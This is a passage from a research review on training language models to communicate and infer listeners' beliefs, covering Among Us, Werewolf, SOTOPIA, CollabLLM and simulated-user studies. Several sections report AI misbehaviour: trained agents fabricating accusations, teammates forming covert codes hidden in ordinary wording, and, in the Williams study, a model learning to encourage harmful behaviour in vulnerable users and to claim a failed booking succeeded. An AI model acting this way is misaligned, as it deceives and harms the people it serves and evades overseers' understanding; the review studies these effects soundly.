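speaking reward = B_t − B_t′

B_t is the sum of the probabilities that all living crewmates give to the real impostor after a message, and B_t′ is the same sum before it. Suppose three crewmates are alive and the impostor is Green. The speaker saw the murder and gives Green 0.9, while the other two give him 0.25 and 0.4. After the speaker's message, those two give him 0.5 and 0.6, so the sum rises from 1.55 to 2.00 and the speaker's reward is the difference, 0.45. Impostors train with the sign reversed, so they are rewarded for making the crewmates less sure who the impostor is.

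The untrained model and an untrained version with 7 billion parameters each won fewer than 20% of their games. A model trained with reinforcement learning alone won much more often, and adding the listening loss brought another large improvement. The full method, with both additions, won about twice as often as reinforcement learning alone and more than three times as often as the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. In later rounds, Sarkar and colleagues trained new impostors to beat these crewmates, but the crewmates still won 51% to 56% of games, depending on the training run.

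Most of the gain came from listening. Adding the speaking reward made a relatively small difference, and some of that could come from a change in the weight of the listening loss instead. According to the paper's list of settings, this weight was 3.0 in the full method but 0.1 in the version without the speaking reward, because it strongly affected stability.

An ablation by Sarkar and colleagues is directly relevant to the 2023 proposal. They took a model that had already learned to identify impostors and continued training it with reinforcement learning alone. The model quickly lost this ability and voted for every player with equal probability. Although the reward for winning was a reward for successful teamwork, it did not preserve the model's ability to infer who the impostor was, which the team needed.

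### What a persuasive crewmate has to know

The listening loss trains a crewmate to work out who the impostor is, a hidden fact about another player that implies something about what that player wants. But the crewmate never has to say what Yellow thinks about Green, or whether Purple missed the murder because she was doing a task. It could learn to identify impostors from regularities such as who was last seen near the body.

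The speaking reward depends on listeners' beliefs, but the program gets these by asking the listeners, so the speaker doesn't have to estimate them. It only has to repeat the kinds of message that have changed listeners' beliefs before. The speaker also has little reason to tell listeners apart, because they all hear the same message and the goal is for all of them to reach the same conclusion. Naming the impostor is a good message in almost any discussion, just as the plain description of the bicycle part was a good reply to almost any customer.

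The messages are consistent with this kind of habit. Trained crewmates often accuse the impostor directly, and Sarkar and colleagues found that naming a player generally makes others more likely to vote against that player. Crewmates also offer evidence, such as a report that Green was leaving the room where the body was. They often make this evidence up. In one discussion, Red speaks and Yellow immediately claims that Orange killed Red. Red later says "I am Player Orange". The group still votes out Orange, who is the impostor.

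A speaker could invent convincing accusations by modeling its listeners in detail, or just by having a general sense of what a convincing accusation sounds like. The game's records could help distinguish the two. A speaker that tracks what its listeners have seen should avoid inventing a sighting in a room where one of them was at the time. Researchers could also replay the same discussion with one difference, such as whether Purple witnessed the murder, and check whether the speaker changes what it says. Sarkar and colleagues did neither, and they ran no theory-of-mind test before or after training.

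They noticed that models without the speaking reward already produced coherent messages and shared their suspicions, and concluded that learning to listen had indirectly improved speaking. That would be evidence that better inference leads to better communication, the reverse of the 2023 proposal. But a team that identifies impostors more accurately also votes better, so its higher win rate does not show how much its messages improved.

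### A child model that wants to be understood

A reward for being understood need not involve any hidden information. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Xu, Ralston and colleagues (2025) trained a very small "child" model (2.9 million parameters) in conversations with Google's Gemini, which played its parent. The child had already learned to predict text by training on about 725,000 words of parents' speech to infants. In each conversation, Gemini set up a play scene and talked with the child for 25 turns. In a separate prompt, Gemini played a teacher and scored how intelligible the child's latest utterance was, from 0 to 100. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring utterances more likely.

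Intelligibility increased over training, by roughly 12 points across some 4,000 rounds if we take the reported slope at face value. The child's grammar and knowledge of meaning did not consistently improve:

| Measure | Before interaction | After interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Match between the model's word groupings and parts of speech (correlation) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Grammatical endings and compounds for invented words | 5 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
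| Match between word groupings and categories of meaning (correlation) | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Picking the odd word out of three | 51.0% | 52.0% |

The change in the third row was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that interaction may matter more for the pragmatics of language than for its structure, and suggest that the child learned to make itself understood by keeping its utterances simple. Its speech also became more like that of real children, including when it answered questions from real parents.

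The improvement in intelligibility is less certain than the lack of improvement in grammar. Gemini's score was both the reward and the measure of success, so the child may have learned to produce what Gemini rates highly. GPT-4's scores for 125 of the utterances correlated only moderately with Gemini's (0.57). The parent's side of the conversation also changed as its instructions gradually raised the child's age from 12 to 36 months, which could have affected how easy the replies were to understand.

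Xu and colleagues did not measure mental-state modelling, and their reward does little to encourage it. The child has no private message to convey. Gemini rates whether an utterance reads as a clear and specific request, and nothing checks whether the parent understood what the child meant. A child that said "I want the red ball" whenever a red ball was in the scene could score well without tracking whether its parent could see the ball, at least until the penalty for repetition took effect.

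### Practice at getting one's way in conversation

In negotiation and persuasion, partners can have information worth hiding from each other. In SOTOPIA, a simulated social environment, two language models play characters in scenes that call for bargaining, persuasion, collaboration or accommodation. Each model is given a goal that is hidden from the other. After the conversation, a third model scores how well each character achieved its goal, as well as other qualities such as how well it maintained the relationship.

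Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, used these conversations to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. A single score for the whole conversation can't show which remarks helped, so they had GPT-4o read complete conversations and rate each utterance's contribution. The basic reward for an utterance is

r_t = G × A_t

where G is the final score and A_t, between 0 and 1, is the utterance's share of the credit. They did this for goal completion, maintaining the relationship and seeking knowledge, and averaged the rescaled results. A second model learned to predict the combined reward from the conversation up to that point, and its predictions supplied the reward during reinforcement learning.

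On the 14 hardest scenes, the trained model scored 7.17 for goal completion with GPT-4o as its partner, while GPT-4o scored 6.97 in the same role. With a partner trained only to imitate GPT-4o's conversations, the trained model scored 7.81, while a model trained only by the same imitation scored 6.76. The improvement held across five partner models and five judges, which is better evidence against overfitting to one partner than most studies in this area provide.

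Human raters gave lower scores than GPT-4o and saw less benefit from adding relationships and knowledge to the reward. GPT-4o gave the full method 7.81 and a version that rewarded only goal completion 7.21, while people gave them 5.89 and 5.80. People saw a larger difference between the full method and an earlier one, SOTOPIA-π, which they scored 5.41.

Rewarding only the relationship score raised goal completion from 6.76 to 7.24, slightly above the 7.21 from rewarding goal completion itself. A model can apparently achieve much of its goal by being agreeable, whatever its partner believes. Asking questions also helps somewhat, since rewarding only knowledge-seeking nearly doubled the knowledge-seeking score and raised goal completion to 6.93.

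The timing of the ratings mattered more. When the raters saw only the conversation up to each utterance, the trained model scored 6.69, no better than imitation. When they saw how the conversation turned out, it scored 7.81. The partner's responses evidently contain information that a judge can't guess in advance. But the trained model gets this information only through a predicted score, much like Nguyen's imagined listener, and the reward doesn't depend on how a partner reacts to the utterance the model has just produced.

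The main experiments don't test theory of mind. Success in a negotiation with hidden goals could require estimating what the other side wants, but the goal scores can't show how often success required this.

### Reading hidden roles and moving votes

A larger set of game experiments separates inference about other players from influence over them. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) started by rewarding one player only for its side's victory. The other players were pretrained language models that did not learn. The results were erratic across six games. The average reward in Werewolf, where villagers try to identify the wolves among them, reached about 0.88 during training but ended at about 0.38. Secret Hitler, a game of elections and policies, had the best final result, about 0.63.

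They then trained particular skills directly. In one task, a model read part of a game transcript and earned a reward for naming each player's team or the hidden wolves. Qwen2.5-7B improved from about 55% to 78% in Avalon and from about 46% to 65% in Werewolf. Other models improved too, although the preprint marks one of its Avalon curves as a placeholder for an unfinished run.

The largest gains came late in games, when more evidence was available. In Werewolf, the model received a score combining how many wolves it found with how many of its accusations were right. Training raised this score from about 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day of the game, and from about 0.34 to 0.75 on the third. The model was therefore using what players had said and done, and had not just learned the answer format.

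Influencing other players was a separate task. In One Night Werewolf, a model played the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and tries to get the others to vote for someone else. The share of votes that went to the Minion's chosen target rose by 2.1% to 28.7%, depending on the model. In Avalon, Zhang and colleagues had the other players vote on a proposed team before and after the trained model's message, which is a good way to isolate the effect of speech. Every model became better at moving the vote in the intended direction.

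These tasks show that researchers can train a model to influence others without training it to infer what they think. The Minion already knows who the werewolf is, so it doesn't have to infer anyone's role. Knowing whom the other players suspect may help it, but a model can also learn to make accusations that persuade most groups.

The Assassin in the game Avalon is the opposite case. One player on the good side, Merlin, knows who the evil players are but has to hide this. If the good side completes its missions, the Assassin can still win by identifying Merlin. Zhang and colleagues trained models in four separate roles, rewarding only the final result, and only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. As it improved, it spoke less, often agreeing briefly during the missions and focusing on the final choice.

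The Assassin has to identify Merlin by finding the player who acts on knowledge that others lack. This is close to modelling mental states, though telltale voting patterns might be enough to identify Merlin. The Assassin became better at this while contributing less to the conversation, seemingly because its reward depended heavily on one inference about another player. The other three roles involved more communication and a wider mix of skills, and their results remained noisy.

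Finally, Zhang and colleagues trained whole teams, rewarding both inference and influence. In six-player Werewolf, the inference score rose from about 0.05 to 0.70, the influence score from about 0.10 to over 0.60, and the win rate from about 25% to nearly 100%. Because the training rewarded both abilities, these results don't show that one helped the other. To test whether learning to influence others improves inference, they would have to reward only influence, in a role where there is something to infer, and then measure inference.

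In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues also tested prompting without any training, telling models to track hidden roles, to plan their influence on others, or to do both. Planning influence alone reduced Qwen3-4B's win rate in Werewolf from 21% to 12%, but doing both raised it to 34%. Persuasion may do harm when a player convinces the group to eject the wrong person. Three other models gained slightly more from planning influence than from tracking roles, so the effect was not general.

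| Study | Partners in training | What earned reward | Partners outside training | Test of mental-state modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues | Learning crewmates, one fixed crewmate, and impostors | Winning, identifying the impostor, moving beliefs towards the truth | New impostors, but the same fixed crewmate | None |
| Xu and colleagues | Gemini | Gemini's intelligibility score | Real parents' recorded speech, for similarity to children only | None |
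| Yu, Qi and colleagues | Copies of the model | Predicted contribution to goal, relationship and knowledge | Five partner models | None in the main experiments |
| Zhang and colleagues, single-skill tasks | Fixed pretrained models, or transcripts | Naming hidden roles, or moving votes | Gains measured over the course of training | Accuracy at naming hidden roles in the same games |

### Private codes and familiar partners

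Models trained together can learn strategies that would fail with other partners. When Sarkar and colleagues let all the crewmates learn at once, the crewmates sometimes produced only blank lines on their turns to speak, then voted for the impostor because it was the only player who said anything. In other runs, the crewmates all waited in the starting room, where they would witness any murder or could vote out whoever left. These teams won nearly every game in the first round of training. An impostor who knew about the convention of silence could beat it by keeping quiet too, and a crewmate who didn't know about it would be voted out for speaking.

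Silence is an extreme example of a code. It gives the team exactly the information it needs without any player modelling what a particular teammate believes, which is why a high win rate can mislead. Zhang and colleagues report near-perfect results for six-player Werewolf, but the teammates had trained together, so it would be useful to test a trained player with teammates from another training run.

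To fix the problem, Sarkar and colleagues froze one crewmate that had learned only to listen, so it would not adopt new conventions and the others had to remain intelligible to it. The researchers describe this as a solution to the silent games but do not report win rates for otherwise identical teams with and without the frozen player. Having one stable partner prevents the team from developing a code that works only if every player adopts it. But it gives the other crewmates little practice with different partners, and they may have learned habits that suit this one listener.

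A second remedy is to penalize the model for drifting from the original model, as RLHF also does, which keeps its language close to ordinary English. When Sarkar and colleagues set this penalty too low, every model trained with reinforcement learning began producing random tokens within a few rounds and stopped improving. They also trained the models to predict what they would observe next in the game, which stopped tokens meant for actions from appearing in the discussion.

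This keeps messages readable, but they can still mislead. Citing earlier work on covert signalling, *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025) warns that systems trained together may use ordinary-looking language to carry other meanings. If two agents learned that "I think" means "I saw it" and "I believe" means "I am guessing", a penalty on unlikely words would do little to discourage this code. An outsider would find every sentence readable but miss the distinction the agents relied on.

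Agents can also overfit to a partner without developing a code. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (Vaithilingam Sudhakar, 2024) discusses this problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Agents from different learning algorithms settle on different strategies and do badly when paired. Even with a single algorithm, agents trained for two players fail when a third joins.

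Varying the roles and instructions may not be enough to prevent narrow habits. *GIFT* (2026) trained a model on "Who's the Spy", a game in which all players but one receive the same secret word and each must describe their word without giving away too much. The experimenters randomised the model's role and speaking order and used four versions of the rules. In testing, the model still tended to repeat identical or very similar descriptions. A safe description may work in many positions, but a player who tracked what the others had revealed would have reason to change it.

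The best evidence on training with varied partners comes from agents that don't use language. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (in *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) built five populations of training partners for Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare meals together. They trained one agent with each population, then paired each agent with partners it hadn't trained with. The agent trained with the most varied population, as measured by the tasks its members performed, was the worst teammate, with a normalised score of 0.24 compared with 0.51 for the best.

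They also measured how far each agent relied on its partner's earlier behaviour, by secretly replacing the partner halfway through a game:

Δᵢⱼ = Jᵢᵢ − Jᵢⱼ

Jᵢᵢ is the average score when the agent plays the whole game with partner i, and Jᵢⱼ is the average score when partner j takes over midway. A large drop from Jᵢᵢ to Jᵢⱼ suggests that the agent had adapted to i and was unprepared for the change. The agent that worked best with strangers had an average drop of 32.8. The agent from the most varied population instead had an average rise of 8.6, which suggests that it played much the same way with everyone.

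Across the five populations, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.7 with success among strangers, while the measures of variety had correlations between −0.4 and 0.3. Five populations are too few to be conclusive, and they also differed in their range of skill. Members of the most varied population were all about equally good, while the other methods deliberately included partners from earlier in training. An agent that never meets a weak cook has less reason to notice what its partner can do. Still, the result fits the argument that variety helps only if it changes the best response and the agent can detect it.

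### Whether practice with partners carries over

None of these experiments shows that learning to communicate with other models improves performance on stories like Sean's, or on the traveller's missed alerts. Zhang and colleagues come closest, but before and after training they tested their models on the same hidden roles that the training rewarded. Outside their game, Sarkar and colleagues tested only how well models that had learned to listen predicted words in LAMBADA, a collection of passages with the last word missing. The models became worse at this. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better, rose from 6.2 to 7.3, while its accuracy in the game rose from 20% to 62%.

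*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives reason to doubt that skills learned in one game will transfer. The models in the partner experiments are also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so larger models might generalise better from the same training.

A model can also appear to come to understand its partners without any training. In the prompting-only experiment in *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026), Claude agents played 100 hands of poker at a time. Those that could save notes between hands wrote descriptions of their opponents and used them to plan bluffs, while those without notes showed no sign of opponent models. However, the raters judged the agents largely by their notes, so this contrast is weaker evidence than it seems. When Lin and Hou compared 56 of the descriptions with how the opponents had really played, 55.4%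 were right about the direction of the difference, not significantly better than chance. A training study would therefore need to give its untrained model the same memory and instructions as the trained one, or researchers could mistake the effect of taking notes for the effect of learning.

Researchers could test transfer by extending the comparison between a copy trained with partners and a copy trained in mathematics. They would train two copies on the same communication game, one with partners who have seen different things and the other with partners who all know the same facts. If learning to be understood is enough to teach a model to represent mental states, both copies should improve more on belief tests than the mathematics copy. If the model also has to track what each partner knows, only the copy whose partners have seen different things should improve more than the mathematics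 copy.

The partner-swapping measure would also work here. Halfway through a conversation about the Leiden train, the traveller could hand her phone to her brother, who has read a different alert. If nothing in the messages reveals the change, an assistant that was tracking what she knew should start giving him the wrong fact, while one that relies on a fixed reply should do no worse than before. In a second version, he would say who he is and which alert he has read, and the assistant that tracks its partner should recover.

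## Language models trained on human or simulated-user feedback

The assistants people use every day learned mostly from judgements of their replies, not from games with other models. In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to raters' choices between pairs of replies. A common formula links those choices to the score R that the model gives each reply:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

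If raters choose A over B 60% of the time, the best-fitting scores differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

### What a comparison of two replies rewards

In the bicycle example, the technical term works for every expert but only one novice in five, while the plain description works for four in five people in each group. Suppose 60% of raters are experts, and each rater prefers the reply more likely to work for someone like them. Raters would then prefer the term in 60% of comparisons. But if the assistant used the term with all the raters, it would work for only 68% of them, while the description would work for 80%.

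The reply with the term scores higher because each comparison records which reply a rater preferred, but not by how much. The experts' slight preference therefore outweighs the novices' strong one, because there are more experts. Reinforcement learning then amplifies the majority's preference. If the penalty for drifting from the original model has a weight of 0.1, a model that initially gave the two replies equally often would end up using the term about 98% of the time.

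This kind of training can still teach a model a lot about listeners in general, such as that they like relevant and well-organised answers. It teaches much less about individuals. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only what works on average. Their point is about exploiting raters' weaknesses, but the same limit applies to helping raters. The limit is weaker when annotators chat with the model themselves, as in some of Anthropic's early data collection, because their messages reveal something about them.

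The request can also contain hints about how much the user knows. If someone asks about "the knob thing by the back wheel", raters may assume the writer is a novice and prefer a plain description, even if the raters themselves are experts. Training then rewards the model for adapting to such wording. How much a model learns about users this way depends on how well raters imagine the person who asked.

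When raters compare single replies, the bicycle assistant also has little incentive to ask about a user's experience, because the raters never see the better answer the question would have led to.

### Fewer questions, in different places

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, tested whether language models check that they have understood. They counted three "grounding acts", which speakers use to build shared understanding: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". They took 100 human conversations from each of three settings (emotional support, language teaching and persuasion) and gave a model each conversation up to the point where the supporter, teacher or persuader spoke next. GPT-4 then classified the human's real turn and the model's version of it. These are the results for emotional support:

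| Speaker | Follow-up (%) | Acknowledgement (%) | Clarification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.8 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 12.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Mistral 7B after supervised fine-tuning | 20.0 | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| The same model after DPO | 16.0 | 19.1 | 0.9 |

The difference in acknowledgements probably exaggerates the gap. Shaikh and colleagues counted a message as an acknowledgement only if it did nothing else. A long reply that began with "I understand" and then gave advice did not count, and assistants write many replies like that.

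To find the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B themselves and saved ten copies during each stage. Supervised fine-tuning had no clear effect on how closely the model's grounding acts matched the human's at each turn. During DPO, a form of preference training, agreement fell for all three acts as training went on (correlations between −0.70 and −0.89). Only follow-up questions became rarer, while acknowledgements became more common and appeared in the wrong places more often. This model therefore only partly supports the paper's conclusion that preference training reduces grounding acts. The 7B Llama models that other researchers had trained on human preferences support it better, since after DPO their rate of grounding acts was 12.1% lower on average and their agreement with people 42.5% lower.

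One possible reason is that preferred replies in the training data contained questions less often than rejected ones. In UltraFeedback, the dataset used to train Mistral, the rates were 13.8% and 18.4%. These preferences are synthetic, so they are not direct evidence of what people choose.

Telling GPT-3.5 to ask questions when necessary raised its follow-up rate to 42.3%, far above the human rate. Its agreement with people about where follow-ups belong rose from a Cohen's κ of 0.12 to 0.26, compared with 0.36 between two people. Its agreement on clarifying questions stayed at chance. The model could evidently produce questions but was poor at judging when someone needed one.

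All of these models are now old. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) later tested GPT-4o on ambiguous and clear questions. It asked for clarification on 15.4% of the ambiguous questions and 4.4% of the clear ones, so it responded to ambiguity a little but usually answered anyway. We can't infer a trend from the two studies, because answering questions about a text is a different task from supporting someone in distress, and newer models have since replaced GPT-4o.

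Both studies measured models' attempts to check understanding, not understanding itself. A model may correctly guess what the user wants without a clarifying question, or it may produce a question and then ignore the answer.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

CollabLLM is a training method that lets a question earn credit for the answer it makes possible. Wu and colleagues score a reply m by continuing the conversation several times and averaging how well it turns out:

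reward(m | h, g) = E[R*(h, m, f | g)]

Here h is the conversation so far, g is the user's goal, f is what happens next, and R* is a score for the whole conversation. R* is the sum of a score for how well the final product matches a reference solution, a penalty for the number of tokens the user reads and writes, and a language-model judge's rating of the interaction.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user, because waiting for people to continue every conversation would be too slow. Its prompt includes the user's goal, which the assistant doesn't see, and an instruction to write in the style of the user's earlier messages. To save computation, the simulation covers only the next few exchanges.

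In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately writes code that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user never asked for. The trained model first asks about such choices and ends up with code that passes every test. A judge that sees only the first reply scores the original model's code higher because it looks more complete. When the score also covers the next two or three exchanges, the trained model's question scores higher.

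Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks with simulated users. They compared the trained model with the original and with a version prompted to ask questions.

| Measure | Original | Prompted to ask | Trained (online DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of document to the target article (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passes its tests (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Correct mathematics answers (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
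| Interactivity when writing documents (out of 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Model's tokens per document conversation | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the best baseline, though the gains over the prompted model are only 1.8 to 4 points. Interactivity improved much more, but the training reward included a judge's rating of it. An ablation provides better evidence that part of the gain comes from counting what happens later in the conversation. When Wu and colleagues applied the same kinds of score to the immediate reply alone, the model did worse on the document task.

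In another test, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original. Some participants liked that the trained model asked about things they hadn't considered. One complained that it asked for information they had already given, which we would not expect from a system that keeps track of its user.

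The study shows better dialogue, but it did not measure whether the model got better at estimating what the user wanted. Much of the benefit could come from a habit of asking questions before starting work. The closest test compared how often the model asked for clarification on ambiguous and clear questions. After training on coding conversations only, it did so on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3%, and on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. The difference between the two rates grew from about 7 points to 25, so the model became better at telling when to ask, and more likely to ask overall. However, these questions are ambiguous because of how they relate to a text, and a model can recognise that without any information about a particular user.

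Simulated users would make it easy to measure directly how well an assistant infers what a user wants, because each one has a written goal. Researchers could pause a conversation after every turn, ask a copy of the assistant what the user wants, and compare its answer with the goal. If training improved the documents but not these guesses, the assistant would have learned to work better with users without learning to infer their goals more accurately.

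### Learning to say less to a familiar partner

People who refer to the same thing repeatedly tend to shorten what they call it. A visitor might first need directions to "the eighth-floor patio of the computer science building", but later only to "the patio". The shorter name is a convention that depends on what the two people have already said to each other. Language models don't usually form such conventions by themselves, but two research groups have used quite different methods to train them to do it.

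Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, trained a model without a partner. They searched 2,000 television scripts for people and things that characters mention more than once, and made over 21,000 preference pairs. Some pairs taught the model to prefer the shorter later mention to repeating the full description, and others taught it to use the full description the first time. The researchers also added a marker that the model produces before it mentions something again.

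In the test, a model described one of four everyday objects without naming it, and GPT-4o-mini had to pick the right one. Each object came up six times. The trained Gemma model shortened its descriptions by 26% over the game, from 42.1 to 31.0 characters, and the trained Llama model by 14%. GPT-4o-mini also chose more accurately as the game went on. The untrained models' descriptions often got longer. People shortened their descriptions to 17.3 characters, excluding the 35.5% of participants who kept changing their descriptions, apparently because they misunderstood the instructions.

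Hua and colleagues acknowledge that people shorten what they say to save effort while still being understood, and that the study's models "have no awareness of these considerations". The models learned from scripts that later mentions of something are shorter, and no listener's reaction affected the training.

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) used a listener's guesses to train a 12-billion-parameter model. Two copies of the model, one as speaker and one as listener, played a game with four pictures. On each turn, the speaker produced four descriptions of the target picture, and the listener guessed the target from each one. Training then favoured the shortest description that led to a correct guess over every longer one and every one that led to a wrong guess.

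This reward leads to shorter descriptions over time, even though it doesn't compare a description with earlier ones, because a short phrase that would fail in the first round can succeed once the listener has seen a fuller version. With human listeners, who had played no part in training, the speaker's messages about photographs became 41% shorter over a game while success rose by about 15%. People also responded 52% faster by the fourth time a picture came up. This is good evidence that the speaker had not learned a private code, which was a risk in the games where models trained together.

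Both parts of the reward, success and brevity, were necessary. When Vaduguru and colleagues rewarded only success, the speaker was more accurate, but its messages grew 7% longer over the game. A simulated listener did little better than chance when they rewarded only brevity.

People confirmed that the speaker became easier to understand. But it didn't have to estimate anything hidden, because the listener saw the same pictures and the same record of earlier turns. It could have improved by repeating the words that worked last time and dropping a few. To test for more than that, researchers could swap the listener halfway through, as in the Overcooked experiment. "The patio" means nothing to someone who missed the first conversation, so a speaker that tracks what its listener knows should go back to the full description. A speaker that follows the written record would keep using the short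 one, because the full description is still in the text. The same test would suit the models trained on television scripts, since their training rewarded a full description for anything the text hadn't mentioned yet and didn't account for who had heard earlier mentions.

### Learning which users to mislead

Unlike annotators' ratings, user feedback comes from the person the model has been talking to, so the model can learn how different kinds of people respond. Williams and colleagues studied what happens when some users reward bad behaviour.

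Researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to get a thumbs up and avoid a thumbs down from simulated users. In one setting, the user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as using drugs. Some users, whom the researchers call "gameable", approve when the chatbot encourages them to give in, while the others prefer sound advice. The model's input also describes the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent.

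When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Two users whose backgrounds were almost identical apart from the description of their character got opposite replies. Williams and colleagues report that the model also targeted gameable users when their backgrounds did not call them gullible.

Even a group this small can matter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and they approve of encouragement 90% of the time and sound advice 20% of the time. Other users approve of encouragement 5% of the time and sound advice 80% of the time. A model that always gives sound advice gets approval in 78.8% of conversations, while one that switches to encouragement for the gameable users gets 80.2%. The gain is tiny, but the reward includes no penalty for switching. The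 switch would also barely change an average satisfaction score, and in the experiment, the trained model scored no differently from the original on existing tests of flattery and toxicity.

This training meets both conditions that make it useful to distinguish between listeners, because the best reply differs between users and the model can tell which kind it is addressing. The model's reply changed with the user, which is better evidence of sensitivity to the interlocutor than anything measured in CollabLLM or the picture games. But this is not cooperation, because the model learned which users it could harm and still get approval from. In the 2023 proposal, a model learns to take a user's perspective because that helps it serve the user.

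The model also need not have represented anyone's beliefs. A description of the user's character was enough to predict which reply would earn approval, so the model could have relied on a link from "dependent" to "encourage". When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning, it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This is weak evidence of how the model produced the advice, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its reply.

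In another of their settings, an assistant tries to book a ticket and the booking tool fails. Admitting the error tends to earn a thumbs down, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. This lie works only on users who don't know about the failure. But none of the simulated users could see it, so always claiming success would work as well as tracking what each user knew. Researchers could distinguish the two strategies by showing the error to half the users. In the original experiment, when another language model was used to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying but began to talk people out of making the booking.

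Llama-3-8B-Instruct, simulating users, supplied most of the feedback, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected trouble. The study therefore shows what this training teaches a model if such users exist, but not how common they are or how strongly real people would reward the behaviour. With real users, a model would also have no note describing their character and would have to infer it from what they write. Williams and colleagues argue that running the experiment on real people would be costly and possibly unethical. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding questions. That result makes it more plausible that models would learn to exploit real people, but it doesn't show that they would target particular ones.

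### Whether simulated users are too easy

An instruction-tuned model that plays a user tends to be cooperative, well organised and predictable. Because these simulated users say what they want and all behave alike, an assistant that trains with them has little need to work out their goals or tell them apart. If this objection is right, simulated conversations could improve how an assistant converses without teaching it anything about real users.

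Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the simulator matters. They trained copies of a small, 3-billion-parameter assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. The simplest simulator was a model told to play a user with a particular goal. A second began with real users' opening messages, and a third added personas, such as an impatient person who wants short answers. For the last simulator, they fine-tuned the same model on real users' messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Language-model judges with access to the user's goal, which was hidden from the assistant, scored each conversation out of ten.

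In the main test, 283 human participants worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with simple role-play won 50.6% of comparisons with the original assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained with imitations of real users won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the role-play version.

The researchers also paired the assistants with simulators they hadn't trained with. The judges' scores below are out of 100.

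| Simulated user in the test | Original assistant | Trained with simple role-play | Trained with role-play and personas | Trained with imitation of real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Imitation of real users | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Imitation of users from another period | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

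The assistant trained on simple role-play scored as well as the best assistant when tested with the simulator used in its training, but about 10 points lower than the best when tested with imitations of real users. A developer who tested it only with the training simulator would miss this gap. With imitated users, the difference between assistants trained on imitation and those trained on role-play also grew as conversations went on.

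Making role-play more varied helped only partly. On a benchmark based on real conversations, an assistant trained using role-play with real opening messages beat one trained using simple role-play 55.2% of the time. Adding personas brought no clear further gain (51.0%, with a margin of error of 2.8 points). A larger role-playing model didn't help significantly either, but a larger model fine-tuned on real users did. Suh and colleagues suggest that more capable models role-play more fluently without becoming more like real users.

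These results support the objection to role-play, but they don't prove that it never works. Wu and colleagues also trained with a role-playing simulator, and people preferred the resulting assistant. Their assistant was larger than Suh and colleagues', and their reward accounted for what followed each reply. Their participants also rated one assistant over a whole conversation, whereas Suh and colleagues' participants compared single replies. Comparing single replies could undervalue a clarifying question that leads to a better document.

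Like CollabLLM, this study found better dialogue but did not measure whether the assistant estimated the user more accurately. The gains seem specific to interaction. Compared with simple role-play, training on imitated users helped most with creative writing, role-playing and editing, and made no significant difference to mathematics or coding. This counts against the idea that the assistant simply became more capable in general. But participants said they chose replies because they were well organised, personal or natural, and an assistant can learn to write such replies without working out what a particular person knows.

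Imitating real users doesn't guarantee the kind of variety that rewards mental-state modelling either. The fine-tuned simulator withholds information and writes ambiguously, as people do, so the assistant has more to work out. But the simulator is trained only to predict a user's next message, so the beliefs it expresses may not stay consistent from one message to the next. If the traveller on her way to Leiden seems not to know about the platform change in one message and mentions it in the next, the assistant gains little by tracking what she knows.

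The experiment with gameable users suggests that even quite crude simulated users can teach a model to distinguish between people. Those users differed in one trait, which the model could detect and which changed the reply they rewarded. To reward cooperative user modelling, researchers could give each simulated traveller a private record of the alerts she has read, updated only with what she learns in the conversation. They would reward the assistant only if the traveller boards the right carriage at the right platform. Messages from real travellers would make her sound realistic, and the private record would give the assistant a reason to find out what she had missed.

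## Training a listener model and measuring communication

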